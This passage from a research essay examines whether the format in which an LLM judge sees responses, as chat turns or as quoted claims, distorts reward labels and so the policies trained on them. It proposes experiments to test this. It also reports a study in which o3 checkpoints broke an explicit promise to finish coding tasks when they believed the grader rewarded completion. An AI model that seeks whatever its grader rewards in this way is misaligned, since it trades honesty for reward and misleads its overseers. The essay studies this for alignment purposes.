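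Errors that act as noise can still harm training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell steadily as the share of incorrect annotations rose. Shares of 20% to 30% already lowered accuracy measurably, and the researchers found no safe level. The kind of error may explain why Egashira and colleagues saw so little lasting damage. An incorrect annotation probably rewards the same wrong answer every time, while a random error rewards different responses each time.

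The judge's overall accuracy also matters. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* summarises, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These cut-offs are rough, but they suggest that a format that lowers a judge's accuracy by ten points could make useful training harmful.

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to seek whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They fine-tuned some copies on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and other copies on documents with the two swapped. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time when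 it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The study didn't vary the format in which the grader saw responses, but a model that adapts this much to what its grader rewards might find and use a format's unintended effects on grading sooner than one that only finds them by chance.

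### Chat turns and quoted claims: the untested link

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains one policy on labels for responses shown as chat turns and another on labels for the same responses shown as quoted claims. Any statement about how these two formats affect a trained policy is therefore an inference from how they affect judges.

Deference to speakers could affect training less than the judges' scores imply. The yes rate of Rabbani and colleagues' Qwen judge was about 17 points higher when a speaker gave the answer. That average rise is an offset, which would cancel if every candidate were presented as a speaker's words. The interaction would remain, because the rise was slightly larger for false answers, which narrowed the gap in yes rates between true and false answers by 2.2 points.

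That remainder is an average over many questions, and the interaction could be much larger for some kinds of response. The evidence of an interaction is stronger for text in the judge's own turn. Khullar and colleagues found that this placement lowered a judge's ability to tell working code from broken code, which an offset alone can't do. Wu and colleagues provide the closest evidence that correcting such sensitivity improves outputs. Their reward model trained on paraphrases led to better responses, but they didn't compare chat turns with quoted claims.

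In a direct test, one judge would label a fixed set of response pairs twice as chat turns, in separate runs, and once as quoted claims. The experimenter would train several copies of the same policy on each set of labels and count how often the trained policies make false statements. The difference between the two chat-turn sets would show how much the results vary when the format stays the same.

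Developers can do the first part of this test without training a model. They can collect the pairs whose preferred response changes with the format and check whether the newly preferred responses have something in common, such as a confident tone or a false claim. If they do, the policy can learn to produce that shared feature. Otherwise, the format is more likely to slow training than to change what the policy learns.
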